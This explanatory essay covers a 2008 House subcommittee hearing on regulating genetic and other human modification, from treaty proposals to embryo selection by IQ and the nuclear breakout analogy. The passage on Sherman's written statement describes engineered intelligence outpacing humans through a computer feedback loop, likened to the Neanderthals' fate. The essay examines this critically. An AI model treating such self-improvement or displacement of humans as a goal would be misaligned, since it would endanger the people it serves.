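# Brad Sherman's 2008 House hearing on human modification technologies and a new arms race

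## The hearing, its four witnesses and what each proposed

On 19 June 2008, a subcommittee of the United States House of Representatives, chaired by the California Democrat Brad Sherman, held a hearing of about three hours on whether the genetic alteration of human beings needs international rules. The hearing was titled "Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies: Sensible International Regulation or a New Kind of ...". Human modification here meant changing human bodies or minds through genetics, drugs, implants or links between brains and machines. The official record, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), contains the transcript, the witnesses' written statements and several supporting papers.

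Sherman held the hearing in his Subcommittee on Terrorism, Nonproliferation, and Trade, and he began by admitting that the choice of subject needed more explanation than a hearing on al-Qaeda would have. He had long worried about what he called engineered intelligence, meaning smarter-than-human intelligence created by computer engineers or bioengineers. But he thought he had given up the right to raise it in committee when he left the Science Committee, and he had been waiting for someone in foreign policy to make it a foreign policy question.

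In the spring of 2008, Jamie Metzl proposed a treaty on human genetic engineering modelled on the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Metzl was executive vice president of the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation, and had served on the staff of the National Security Council. His proposal, published as *Brave New World War* in the journal *Democracy*, gave a nonproliferation subcommittee grounds to consider genetics, and Sherman, its chairman, thanked him for it at the hearing. *Democracy*'s editors (2008) announced that the article had "compelled" the subcommittee to act, which somewhat overstates its influence, since Sherman had already been looking for a reason to do so.

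### The terms, and the state of the science

Richard Hayes, executive director of the Center for Genetics and Society, a public affairs institute in California, gave the subcommittee terms for discussing genetic modification. In his written statement, *Is There An Emerging International Consensus* (2008), he classified it by the cells it affects and by its purpose.

| | Therapy (treating a disease or deficit) | Enhancement (raising a capacity above the normal human level) |
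|---|---|---|
| **Somatic** (body cells; children do not inherit the change) | Putting a working gene into the lungs of a patient with cystic fibrosis | Putting genes into an athlete's muscles to add strength |
| **Germline** (eggs, sperm or early embryos; later generations inherit the change) | Putting a working gene into an embryo that has the cystic fibrosis genes | Altering an embryo's muscle genes so that the child grows up stronger |

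By Hayes's account, doctors had tried only somatic therapy in people, with mixed results. A Congressional Research Service memo, which the House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed with the testimony, describes a Paris trial that began in 1999 and treated ten children born without a working immune system. They did better than children given bone marrow transplants, but three later developed a disease like leukaemia because the inserted gene had landed in or near a gene linked to cancer, and one of them died. In 2008 American regulators had not yet approved any gene therapy for sale. The witnesses were discussing rules for genetic enhancement before anyone could do it, and the memo notes that the ethical debate about it rested largely on speculation.

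Preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), by contrast, was routine. Doctors make several embryos by in vitro fertilization, test them and implant only those they choose. This lets a couple at risk of passing on Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, have an unaffected child without altering any genes. Metzl said about three quarters of American fertility clinics used PGD, and some used it to let parents choose a boy or a girl.

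The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. The other members forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Metzl admitted that the treaty was under strain, but he thought its overall record was impressive. Libya, for example, had publicly renounced a secret effort to build the bomb.

### Metzl's arms race and his treaty

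Metzl's argument depends only on governments, companies and parents continuing to chase small advantages, not on any government wanting to create a master race. In the article he imagined a country whose soldiers could get by on an hour of sleep a night, and asked whether its rivals would wait thirty years to learn the side effects before copying it.

Metzl told the subcommittee that a state that opposes human enhancement, or stays out of it, has four options when other states pursue it. It can do nothing and fall behind. It can start enhancing its own people, which may offend its citizens and will probably set off a race. It can try to force the others to stop, which would be dangerous and most likely futile because knowledge spreads so easily. Or it can help build a system of global rules, which Metzl called the least bad of the four. In his article, he had listed only the first three options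 and found it easy to believe that states would go as far as armed intervention.

Metzl's argument depends heavily on a condition he put in brackets in his written statement, that the enhanced people prove "competitively decisive". If the gains turn out small, or take a generation to show, a country loses little by taking the first course. His best evidence of competition came from Singapore, where commentators were arguing that the country had to be at least as permissive as Britain about research on chimeras (embryos that mix human and animal material) to keep its place in the world. This is a real case of one country's rules loosening another's, though the competition was for scientific talent rather than better soldiers.

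The treaty would copy the NPT's bargain. Countries ahead in genetics would share basic science and its benefits, and in return every member would adopt common protocols and pass laws to enforce them at home. These laws might ban reproductive cloning and require any germline change to be made non-inheritable. A committee of experts and ethicists would report each year on developments in each country, and the members would regularly renegotiate the list of abuses. A state that allowed violations on its territory would have to stop them or face sanctions, which might include losing some of the shared benefits. In the article, Metzl had also suggested penalties for states that did not join. Their institutions could not receive research grants from member states, and students from those states might be shut out of foreign genetics programmes.

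Neither of the two prohibitions Metzl named would apply to the soldier who hardly sleeps, as long as his alterations could not be inherited. In the article, Metzl conceded it was "entirely unclear" whether everyone would count better memory or greater strength as an abuse. He kept the terms loose on purpose because the most advanced countries would reject strict ones, so a treaty meant to prevent an enhancement race might well permit enhancement.

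Metzl raised three objections to his own plan. The first was that states arguably need to settle their own standards before they negotiate common ones. He replied that the science was moving too fast to wait. The second was that opponents of legitimate research might use the treaty to stifle it. Relying again on the plan's looseness, he replied that supporters could always point out that harsh terms would drive away the leading countries. The third, which is not in the article, was that private groups rather than states might do the most aggressive work, from ships in international waters or even platforms in space. He replied that agreed standards would create norms that somebody could enforce in such places, but he did not say who.

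Metzl was also more cautious before the subcommittee than in his article, which does not suggest that a treaty should wait. He told the subcommittee that drafting one would be premature, because nobody could yet make designer babies and a better approach might still turn up. He asked instead for the immediate creation of a commission on the national security implications of the genetics revolution.

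### Hayes's count of the world's laws

Hayes thought much of the agreement Metzl hoped to build already existed. His organisation had surveyed the policies of 192 countries and the declarations of the main international bodies, and he concluded that a consensus was emerging on the most consequential technologies. The strongest evidence came from the 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that produced 84 percent of the world's output and had the most developed biotechnology sectors. Of these countries, 97 percent had banned reproductive cloning (making a child genetically identical to an existing person), 83 percent had banned inheritable genetic modification, and 77 percent had banned genetic screening for non-medical purposes. None had explicitly approved any of the three.

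The 97 percent figure for cloning represents 29 of 30 countries. The exception was the United States, which Hayes's table lists as having no national policy on any of these practices.

Such laws were much less common outside the rich countries. Hayes found that 59 states banned reproductive cloning and 133 did not, and he warned that most of the world had no policy at all on these technologies. The unanimity of the states that had legislated is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that hopes to profit from a practice can choose not to legislate on it. In a survey of laws, that government looks the same as one that has never thought about the practice.

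Hayes and Metzl drew opposite lessons from the United Nations' failure to agree on a treaty against human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, and an early procedural vote suggested unanimous support. The talks broke down over research cloning, the making of cloned embryos for experiments, which Britain, China and South Korea wanted to allow and the United States wanted to ban. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Metzl concluded that no consensus existed. Hayes thought the dispute was about research cloning and that agreement on reproductive cloning had survived it. He has a point, but the states still failed to sign a treaty against reproductive cloning because they could not separate the two issues.

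Hayes argued that bans could hold even if competition was as strong as Metzl supposed. He cited the collective action problem, in which choices that suit each person separately leave everyone worse off. A parent might like the idea of a child engineered into a sports star, he wrote, and still not want that child to grow up in a world where everybody's children were engineered and the standard kept rising. Parents who see this can agree to forgo the technology, and in a large society such agreements take the form of law. Hayes would leave hard cases to regulators, as Britain, Canada and France already did. For example, giving a child who lacks a growth hormone gene a normal height looks like therapy, but the same treatment for a healthy, very short child is harder to classify. The argument works within a country, but no legislature can pass such laws between countries, so Hayes too wanted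 treaties.

He proposed that a high-level task force, drawn from all the groups with a stake, compare the options, and he did not choose one himself. The options included Metzl's plan, the 1997 landmine treaty as a model, and a convention proposed by three legal scholars in 2002 to prohibit both reproductive cloning and inheritable modification. He saw the biggest obstacle as the culture wars, which had come to dominate the debate in many countries. Religious conservatives had been the first to speak out on cloning, the debate was soon framed in terms of abortion politics, and many liberals responded with largely uncritical support for the technology. As a result, federal policy had stalled in the United States, and governments avoided the subject internationally.

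### Cameron on the brain and the machine

Nigel Cameron was president of the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies, a new Washington think tank, and a research professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law. He talked mostly about the brain. He believed that the brain-machine interface, a direct link between a human brain and a computer, might be the most significant question of the century because it is where biology and computing become one subject. Of the four witnesses, he came closest to addressing the computing half of Sherman's concern.

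Cameron expected enhancement to grow out of medical treatment. Cochlear implants already fed sound into the nervous systems of deaf people, and neural stimulators treated epilepsy and movement disorders. He argued that the first uses of each new device would be therapeutic and hard to object to, and that the same device could later raise a healthy person's abilities. To show that the idea was not fringe, he cited a 2002 report from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, whose contributors looked forward to brain-to-brain communication and a shift in human evolution. The report had worried the European Commission enough that it convened an expert group in response. Cameron acknowledged that the enthusiasts might be wrong, but if they were right, he feared a race to re-engineer the brain that would produce a "super-race" and destroy the ideals on which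 democracy rests.

Cameron wanted to bring the subject into mainstream policy. European politicians and companies had learned from the fight over genetically modified food that both lose when nobody discusses a technology early, and he wanted Washington to learn this with less damage. He took no position on particular uses, but he distinguished restoring a human function from adding one that humans do not have. This is thin advice for a legislature. He offered one precedent, UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which applies human rights standards to new technologies. He proposed no new treaty or agency, and said nobody had settled which international body should take up the question.

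### Billings on bans that expire

Paul Billings was a physician and geneticist who ran Cellpoint Diagnostics, which was developing cancer tests. He had also chaired the Council for Responsible Genetics, a biotechnology industry watchdog, and his testimony reflected both roles. He subtitled his written statement, *Comments on the International Regulation of Biotechnologies* (2008), "Preserving hope and value". He doubted that any programme to breed improved humans would succeed on a significant scale.

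Billings was stricter about germline modification. In 1999 he, the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the cell biologist Stuart Newman had called for its prohibition in "Human germline gene modification: a dissent", published in *The Lancet* and reprinted in full by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. They argued that it was unsafe because errors in the germline may stay hidden for a generation or more. In one experiment, mice with an added gene developed normally but had high rates of tumours as adults. They also saw no medical need, since PGD, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption already let nearly all couples avoid passing on a known disease. The exception is a couple who both have the same recessive disorder, so that every child would inherit it, but they thought this too rare to justify a new technology. That left enhancement as the main use, which they called a form of eugenics, practised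 by families instead of governments, on descendants who cannot consent.

Billings still favoured a germline ban in 2008, but he set strict conditions for regulation in general. He thought international rules should come only after broad study and a finding of need, based on "real risk not just precaution". They should also be narrow and expire after a time, so that lawmakers have to consider new facts. He counted it as a harm that every prohibition may delay relief for someone who is ill.

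These two positions are hard to reconcile, because the 1999 paper said that further debate should not be taken to mean the method would ever be acceptable, while a ban with an expiry date implies that it might be. Still, Billings, Hayes and Metzl had fairly similar views on inheritable changes. They disagreed more about enhancement. Metzl expected it to lengthen lives and expand memory, and wanted a treaty that would nurture the research. Hayes thought it served no compelling medical purpose and would create new kinds of inequality.

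### Royce's doubts and the press

Before any witness spoke, Ed Royce of California, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, questioned the whole approach. He accepted the danger and called it the opening of "a very grave proliferation issue". But he expected agreement on genetics to be harder to reach than it had been on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear consensus was already weakening. Countries differ over the autonomy of the individual, the United Nations had done only preliminary work, and enforcement might be impossible. He found national laws more promising, but they do little when more and more countries have the science. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, also wondered how countries with different religions and ethics could share one framework, and saw an emerging consensus only against reproductive cloning.

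Sherman had warned in his opening remarks that mockery was the easiest response to the subject. Five days later, Salon's *A human-animal hybrid nonproliferation treaty?* (2008) mocked it mildly. The writer mentioned the hearing alongside the housing crisis and the credit crunch, imagined hybrids emerging from laboratories around the world, and admitted to perhaps reading too much science fiction. The headline presents the treaty as being mainly about hybrids, but the prohibitions Metzl had suggested concerned cloning and inheritance. A more serious report on the Center for Genetics and Society's site opens with a list of supersoldiers, superintelligence, superanimals and supercomputers. It attributes the list to the panelists, but the list was Sherman's, and he had placed the computers just outside the day's scope.

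*The Genetics of Fear*, Henry Greely's serious rebuttal in *Democracy*, called Metzl's treaty unnecessary and potentially dangerous to human well-being. Greely thought Frankenpeople and gene wars made great science fiction, but that reality was less novel and more complicated. Metzl was not persuaded, and in *The designer baby debate could start a war*, a later piece for the news site Quartz, he asks readers to imagine leading a country that has banned embryo selection and genetic alteration while other countries continue the genetic arms race.

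## Sherman's case that a superior intelligence is a security threat

Metzl worried that states would race to enhance their people in any way that gave them an edge, while Sherman worried most about superior intelligence. Sherman made his case in his spoken opening remarks and in a longer written statement, which the House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed directly after them. The two versions differ in important ways.

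### What Sherman said and what he wrote

Sherman's argument starts with his forecast that science could well create super-soldiers, super-intelligence and super-animals. He quoted the futurist Christine Peterson, who holds that a picture of the world in 25 years may be false if it looks like a science fiction film, and is certainly false if it doesn't. Her remark is a good reason to expect surprises, but not to expect the particular ones Sherman forecast.

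Sherman then argued that some state would want these things for military advantage. He said that people who say humanity would never alter the genome for war should read those who once said the same about the atom. He added in writing that the United States had already begun. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was spending millions on a "Peak Soldier Performance" programme and hoped for soldiers who needed less food and sleep. This was the only military programme he cited, and it concerned endurance. Later in the hearing he called avoiding sleep "at most an inch away from intelligence", but said he knew of no unclassified genetic engineering at DARPA.

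Sherman expected some people to reply that the countries with the technology also had the morality to leave it alone. He cited North Korea, which had built nuclear weapons, as a counterexample. According to the written statement, a government that had kidnapped nearly 500 foreign civilians and starved hundreds of thousands of its own people would hardly have moral qualms about embryos. But the statement also acknowledged that North Korea got the bomb long after the West did, which suggests that it is unlikely to be the first to develop a new technology.

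Sherman's better argument was that Western restraint might not last either. Scientists who would never work on a human embryo might be willing to work on a dolphin's. The techniques would become safer, and people would set aside moral objections for the prospect of curing disease. Implanting computer chips in people, which doctors were already starting to do, might raise fewer moral objections than altering genes.

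Sherman concluded that international controls would probably have to come before the technology. He expected it to take at least a decade to build a consensus on the limits and how to inspect for violations.

Sherman's most dramatic claims appear only in his written statement, where he called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He wrote that more intelligent computers would help build still more intelligent ones, in "a positive feedback loop". The statement ends with the fate of the Neanderthals. His spoken opening gave the impression that the subject was mainly soldiers and animals. When he introduced Metzl a few minutes later, he used the term "engineered intelligence" but left out the nuclear comparison and the feedback loop.

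### The nuclear timeline

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter saying that a nuclear weapon was possible. Six years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed about 25 years after that. Sherman told this story both aloud and in writing. It supports his main point because a treaty that comes after a technology has to accommodate the countries that already have it. By the time the NPT came into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty had to accept all five as nuclear powers.

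The same history shows that proposing controls early is not enough. In 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and it tested its own bomb three years later.

Sherman was less accurate in saying that the prospects for nuclear power and nuclear medicine became visible only after the world had seen the harm. Einstein's letter opens with uranium as a new source of energy, and doctors were treating thyroid patients with radioactive iodine in 1941. Most of the public did hear about the bomb first, however, because the wartime work was secret.

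He drew this contrast because he expected the benefits of genetics and computing to arrive long before the problems. Their introduction would be "gradual, not explosive". This makes sense in the spoken version, because if the technology arrives one treatment at a time, no event like Hiroshima will frighten governments into acting, and they may waste the extra years.

In the written statement, however, the same phrase comes just after the description of the feedback loop, and the two are hard to reconcile. If each generation of computers speeds up the design of the next, progress accelerates, and the last stage could be very short. Both claims can be true if change is slow at first and fast later. But then the decades Sherman counted on for reflection are the slow part, and nobody living through it can be sure when it will end.

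The phrase suits biology better. A biological loop could not run quickly, because a child engineered for high intelligence would need twenty years or more to grow up before helping to engineer anyone else. Sherman applied both his reassurance and his alarm to engineered intelligence as a whole, but the reassurance fits bioengineering and the alarm fits computer engineering.

### The Neanderthals

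Sherman wrote that a new, higher level of intelligence last arose on Earth roughly 50,000 years ago, when our ancestors met the Neanderthals. He added, "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." He assumes that our ancestors were the more intelligent species and that this is why the Neanderthals disappeared.

Neither assumption is secure. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Modern humans spread across Europe and Asia around 50,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago. Archaeologists once commonly explained this by a sudden leap in human mental ability. Many now doubt this leap happened, partly because Neanderthals made glue from birch bark and probably buried their dead. Neanderthal populations were small, scattered and inbred, which would have left them vulnerable to swings in climate or a steady flow of newcomers, even if the newcomers were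 no cleverer. The two groups also had children together, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa still carry roughly 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Researchers have not agreed on a single cause for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

Part of Sherman's warning still holds. An established population can vanish when a competitor arrives, even if the competitor has only a modest advantage and no plan to destroy anyone. But the evidence does not show that the advantage was intelligence.

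The analogy also assumes that a manufactured mind would compete with us as an evolved one did. Sherman addressed this in a speech on engineered intelligence, which the House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed with the hearing. He imagined bioengineers, 30 or 40 years on, starting from human DNA and producing a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain that could beat his listeners' grandchildren on the law school entrance test. He thought such a creature would be dangerous because life built on DNA is ambitious by nature. Microbes that did not seek to survive and replicate left no descendants. A computer, however, might be very intelligent and have no survival instinct. By his own reasoning, the Neanderthal warning applies to minds made from DNA, and to computers only if they somehow acquire ambition.

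### A red line at intelligence

During the questioning, Sherman distinguished moral objections to another country's conduct from security concerns. He said Americans are appalled when Afghanistan denies women their rights, but this does not endanger the United States. Sherman, who is bald, said he would consider it genocide if Singapore bred baldness out of its population, but that this would not be a security problem either. Research that might directly threaten American security, he said, belonged with nonproliferation. He asked Metzl whether diplomats treated treaties on the two kinds of issue differently. Metzl said there was no absolute distinction. He suggested everybody could agree that the human genetic code is a kind of commons, so an inherited change to one person may eventually affect everyone.

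Sherman thought that a scientist who gives someone a gene found in none of the world's six billion people raises a very different issue from parents who choose one embryo over another. Both affect that commons, but only the scientist adds to the stock of human genes.

Sherman proposed, on security grounds, that enhanced intelligence was the one area that needed a treaty. For animals, he would draw the line at any change that made a creature more intelligent than others of its kind. He saw no chance of an agreement against improved animals in general, because they would be too useful. Dogs were guarding the building as he spoke, and he could imagine giving them better noses and more endurance. He feared animals with programmed brains, "biological robot soldiers", and a world in which the country with the cleverest dogs wins the battle. Neither Hayes nor Metzl knew of any international rule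 against altering animal intelligence.

Sherman distinguished between treating people and enhancing them beyond the average. He thought anyone would repair an embryo whose heart was going to fail at 40, and he would also allow treatment for people with severely reduced intellectual capacity. But he argued that a country that tried to create "a nation of super Einsteins" would be a security risk to others.

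Sherman called this line very permissive, which is only partly right. His wording forbids enhancing a person above the average in any respect, so it would rule out a heart built to last well past 100, which threatens nobody. The rule makes more sense if it is restricted to intelligence, but the average is still an odd place to stop, because the threat to another country would come from a large number of people at the very top. The rule would let a country raise a million people from an IQ of 80 to 99 but forbid it to raise one person from 101 to 103.

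Hayes suggested that setting limits would force humanity to ask what it values about itself. Sherman answered that nothing forces us to be rational, and that "the most likely outcome" of these technologies was that what we consider human would not be the dominant species by the end of the century. He offered no estimate or evidence for this, and he left open whether the successors would be machines, animals or our own altered descendants. Earlier he had said that one alternative to everything the hearing was discussing was simply to chant "USA, USA" and make sure that whatever inhabits the next century is at least an American creation.

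### Billings's objections

Billings, the geneticist on the panel, doubted that any of this deserved a security committee's time. He told Sherman that a country inventing a new gun was probably a much bigger threat to American lives than biotechnology that was unlikely to work. Sherman largely agreed. He said the House had an Armed Services Committee for guns, and he would not ask for his subject to get even 1 percent of the money or attention that guns received. This is a fair answer, since a danger can rank far below conventional weapons today and still merit one morning's hearing.

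Billings also questioned the science. He said researchers had published experiments claiming to make laboratory animals more intelligent by altering their genes, based on evidence that the animals learned a maze faster. But the animals were "rather unhappy lab animals in other ways", he said, and tinkering with a very complex system was likely to have unintended results. He did not name the experiments, but his description fits a strain of mice that a Princeton laboratory engineered in 1999, which learned faster than ordinary mice. Other researchers later found that these mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

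Sherman accepted that current science could do none of the things he feared, and thanked God for it. He said that if a nuclear weapon had been scarcely harder to build than a steam engine, nobody would be around to discuss it. But he thought that a failure in 2008 was little evidence about later decades, and that a genetically engineered military dog better than any breeder could produce might be ten or twenty years away. Eighteen years later, that estimate looks optimistic. Billings expected drugs and robotics to give the armed forces what they wanted sooner than genetic engineering would, and his prediction has proved more accurate.

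### What biology can do for intelligence in 2026

Sherman was right and a witness, Hayes, was wrong about whether embryos could be selected for complex traits. Hayes told him this was difficult if not impossible, because it would mean selecting for more than one gene. Sherman said he wished he were as sanguine, since plenty of scientists were looking for the second and third genes. Companies now sell embryo selection based on millions of points in the genome.

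The method is called a polygenic score. Researchers compare the DNA of very many people with their results on cognitive tests, estimate the tiny effect associated with each genetic variant, and add up those effects for the variants that an embryo carries. In its memo for the hearing, the Congressional Research Service wrote that nobody could deliver many genes to the right cells at once, and that a full understanding of the genetics of complex traits was years and probably decades away. Choosing among existing embryos avoids both obstacles, because the clinic has no genes to deliver and can use a statistical prediction without knowing how the genes work.

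The American company Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025 and new prediction models in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, its intelligence model uses about 7 million variants and explains about 19 percent of the within-family variation in cognitive ability that the company examined. For a couple with ten embryos, Nucleus estimates an average gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers. Choosing the top embryo over an average one would gain half that, about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the gap is 10.8 points, which implies a gain of about 5.4.

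A rough calculation supports the 7.2 figure. IQ has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If a score explains 19 percent of the variation across a population, its own spread is 15 × √0.19, or about 6.5 points. Genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, so the spread among embryos from the same parents is 6.5 ÷ √2, or about 4.6 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7.1 points.

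This is a large improvement in a decade. In *Embryo selection*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. Gwern put the upper limit at about 9 points, assuming that common genetic variants explain a third of the variation in test scores. Better intelligence tests might raise that share above 44 percent, which by the same arithmetic would lift the limit to nearly 11 points.

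Embryo selection is still a long way from producing super Einsteins. A couple whose average embryo would grow up to have an IQ of 100 could expect about 107 from the best of ten, higher than roughly 68 percent of people. Selection can only pick from the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce. Going much further would probably require editing many genes at once, and Jonathan Anomaly of the rival company Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that this "may be quite a few years away".

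Even the 7 points are a projection. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and nobody has followed children born after this kind of selection. According to Radar Digital, the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that polices advertising claims, found in September 2026 that the company's evidence did not show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready to be offered to patients, and that choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence fell outside reproductive medicine. The genetics researcher Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided.

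Companies are selling embryo screening anyway. Nucleus uses the slogan "Have your best baby" and offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. So far the push has come from American start-ups and their customers, which supports Sherman's doubts about Western restraint much more than it supports his example of North Korea. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Asked in the abstract, people favoured screening for disease over traits like intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two hypothetical embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

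## What a treaty could forbid, and whether it could be enforced

People who avoid a low IQ in an embryo almost as strongly as heart disease treat both as misfortunes to prevent. A treaty that allowed therapy but forbade enhancement would have to distinguish between the two. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' published transcript, the first long exchange after the opening statements was about whether anyone could make that distinction.

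### A cure that reaches the children

Hayes had testified that countries largely agreed on forbidding inheritable changes. Sherman asked him to imagine an adult with sickle cell disease or Tay-Sachs who is cured by a virus that carries a corrected gene into every cell of the body. The virus would also reach the cells that make eggs or sperm, so the patient's children would not have the disease either. Sherman asked whether the treatment would be forbidden under that consensus.

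Hayes replied that couples at risk could use PGD to have a healthy child. Sherman said he was asking about the adult. Hayes then said doctors could treat an adult's body cells without affecting the eggs or sperm, so the problem need not arise.

Hayes has turned out to be right about sickle cell disease. In December 2023 American regulators approved Casgevy, for which doctors take out a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. Sherman had feared that a ban on inheritable changes would block a cure, but Casgevy doesn't alter eggs or sperm. This also means that patients can still pass on the mutation, and KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that a growing number of people treated by gene editing are in this position. That has become an argument for editing embryos.

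Treatments injected into the body are harder to confine. In a haemophilia trial in 2001, researchers found traces of the carrier virus in a patient's semen, and regulators paused the trial. The traces later disappeared. Sherman's question therefore deserved an answer, and Metzl could have given one from his written statement, which cited a Council of Europe convention that allows a change to the genome only if "its aim is not to introduce any modification" in descendants. A doctor who accidentally alters an adult patient's sperm while trying to cure him does not break that rule, but enforcing it requires somebody to judge the doctor's intentions.

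Sherman then asked what separates choosing an embryo without sickle cell disease from breeding slightly better humans. Hayes thought the gray areas were "rather few", because clinics could mostly test for severe diseases caused by a single gene. Metzl doubted that anyone could draw the line. He said everybody carries many mutations, and selecting against some means selecting for others. Companies now score embryos for intelligence, so Hayes's reason for expecting few hard cases no longer holds.

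The first gene-edited children are a hard case too. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts how news broke in 2018 that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose product HIV uses to enter cells. The embryos had no disease to treat, and clinics could already keep the father, who had HIV, from passing it on by washing his sperm. He wanted to give them a resistance that about 1 percent of people of northern European descent inherit, which makes the edit an enhancement, or perhaps something like a vaccine. Sherman's rule against raising anyone above the average would forbid it.

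Cameron was also less confident than Hayes. He expected pressure for inheritable editing to start with serious diseases, partly because repairing an embryo would offend fewer people than discarding it. He told Royce that he meant political as well as commercial pressure. Events in Britain support his prediction. In 2015 Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small set of the mother's genes to prevent severe disease. Daughters can pass on the replacement genes. By July 2025 eight children had been born through the procedure. In the United States the pressure has come mostly from companies. Origin Genomics, founded in New York in March 2026, says it will correct genes for severe inherited diseases. Editing may not spare many embryos, however, because researchers use up embryos to develop the method, and a clinic would have to discard those in which the edit failed.

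Metzl had suggested that an inserted chromosome might make genetic changes less permanent by carrying chemical switches that turn genes on or off, or instructions that stop a change from being inherited. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports a similar argument from the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan, who think that mechanisms for reversing an edit undermine the ban on inheritable edits. A reliable switch would answer the complaint that descendants cannot consent, since they could undo the change. It would not help a first child harmed before anyone thought to use it, or help distinguish therapy from enhancement.

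### Eight inches from the gold

Even if states agreed on a red line, they could go right up to it and then leave the treaty. Royce pointed out that countries had got around the NPT this way. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Sherman compared the problem to Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. The law forbids stealing the gold, but guards also stop people from getting within eight inches of it. The NPT, at least as some countries read it, has no such barrier. Under that reading, a member can make its own nuclear fuel and get within a few months of a weapon without breaking the rules, then finish the weapon in secret or withdraw from the treaty, a step called breakout.

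Uranium shows why the last step is short. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are of the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need uranium with 3 to 5 percent of that kind, and bombs need about 90 percent. If a plant could keep all 7 useful atoms, it would discard about 860 of the others to reach 5 percent and only about 130 more to reach 90. In practice, a plant that has made reactor fuel has done roughly three quarters of the work of making bomb material and can use the same machines for the rest. Iran, for example, began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, while still a member of the treaty. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025.

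Sherman wanted a biological treaty that would keep countries from getting close to being able to build what it banned. Metzl thought this impossible, because "knowledge finds a way", and said a treaty should police how knowledge was applied. Sherman replied that nobody would accept this approach for uranium, because a government could enrich it to 95 percent and claim to be curious. Metzl said countries would be judged by their actions, whatever they claimed. He would allow limits on research only where it crossed an agreed line, such as reproductive cloning, and he warned that scientists would describe everything else as work against disease. Sherman said he was "a little scared of that".

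For embryo editing, the research and the use that the two were arguing about are very close together. A laboratory that can edit an embryo reliably needs only a fertility clinic to start a pregnancy, and the transfer takes place within days. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that this technique may make engineered embryos possible. American law allows such research with private money but forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is very close to the rule Metzl wanted.

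Uranium breakout is dangerous because a country can have the bomb before others react. A country that secretly engineered a generation of children, by contrast, would wait about twenty years for the advantage, and its rivals would have most of that time to respond. Metzl's rule is therefore safer for inheritable changes than Sherman feared. It is riskier for drugs and brain implants, which work on adults, and for the military dogs Sherman mentioned, which grow up in about two years.

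Hayes had no answer to the Fort Knox problem, but he called it one of the most important at the hearing. States would have to decide what "margin of safety" to leave in front of the red line, and they would need a detailed inventory of the science to do so. He also thought a firm line would help researchers. If every country promised never to bring a human-animal embryo to birth, scientists could mix human and animal cells in a laboratory without anyone suspecting them of planning a birth.

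Britain already had a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research. Sherman predicted that Singapore might allow 28 days to stay ahead, and that another country would then go further than Singapore. In November 2024, Britain's fertility regulator recommended raising the limit to 28 days. Scientists had good reasons to want this, since much of early development happens between days 14 and 28. Still, a limit that a country can change by itself is weak protection against a competitor.

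Publication makes knowledge even harder to limit. When Sherman asked whether any biology should be secret, Hayes cited the published reconstruction of a deadly influenza virus. (He dated the virus to 1912, but it caused the pandemic of 1918.) Billings said that science without publication is "a risky business", because other laboratories cannot check it. Both points are sound. A treaty could perhaps keep instructions for making a few germs secret, but hiding the methods of embryo editing would also hide evidence that they are unsafe.

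### The wrong treaty, or the wrong classes

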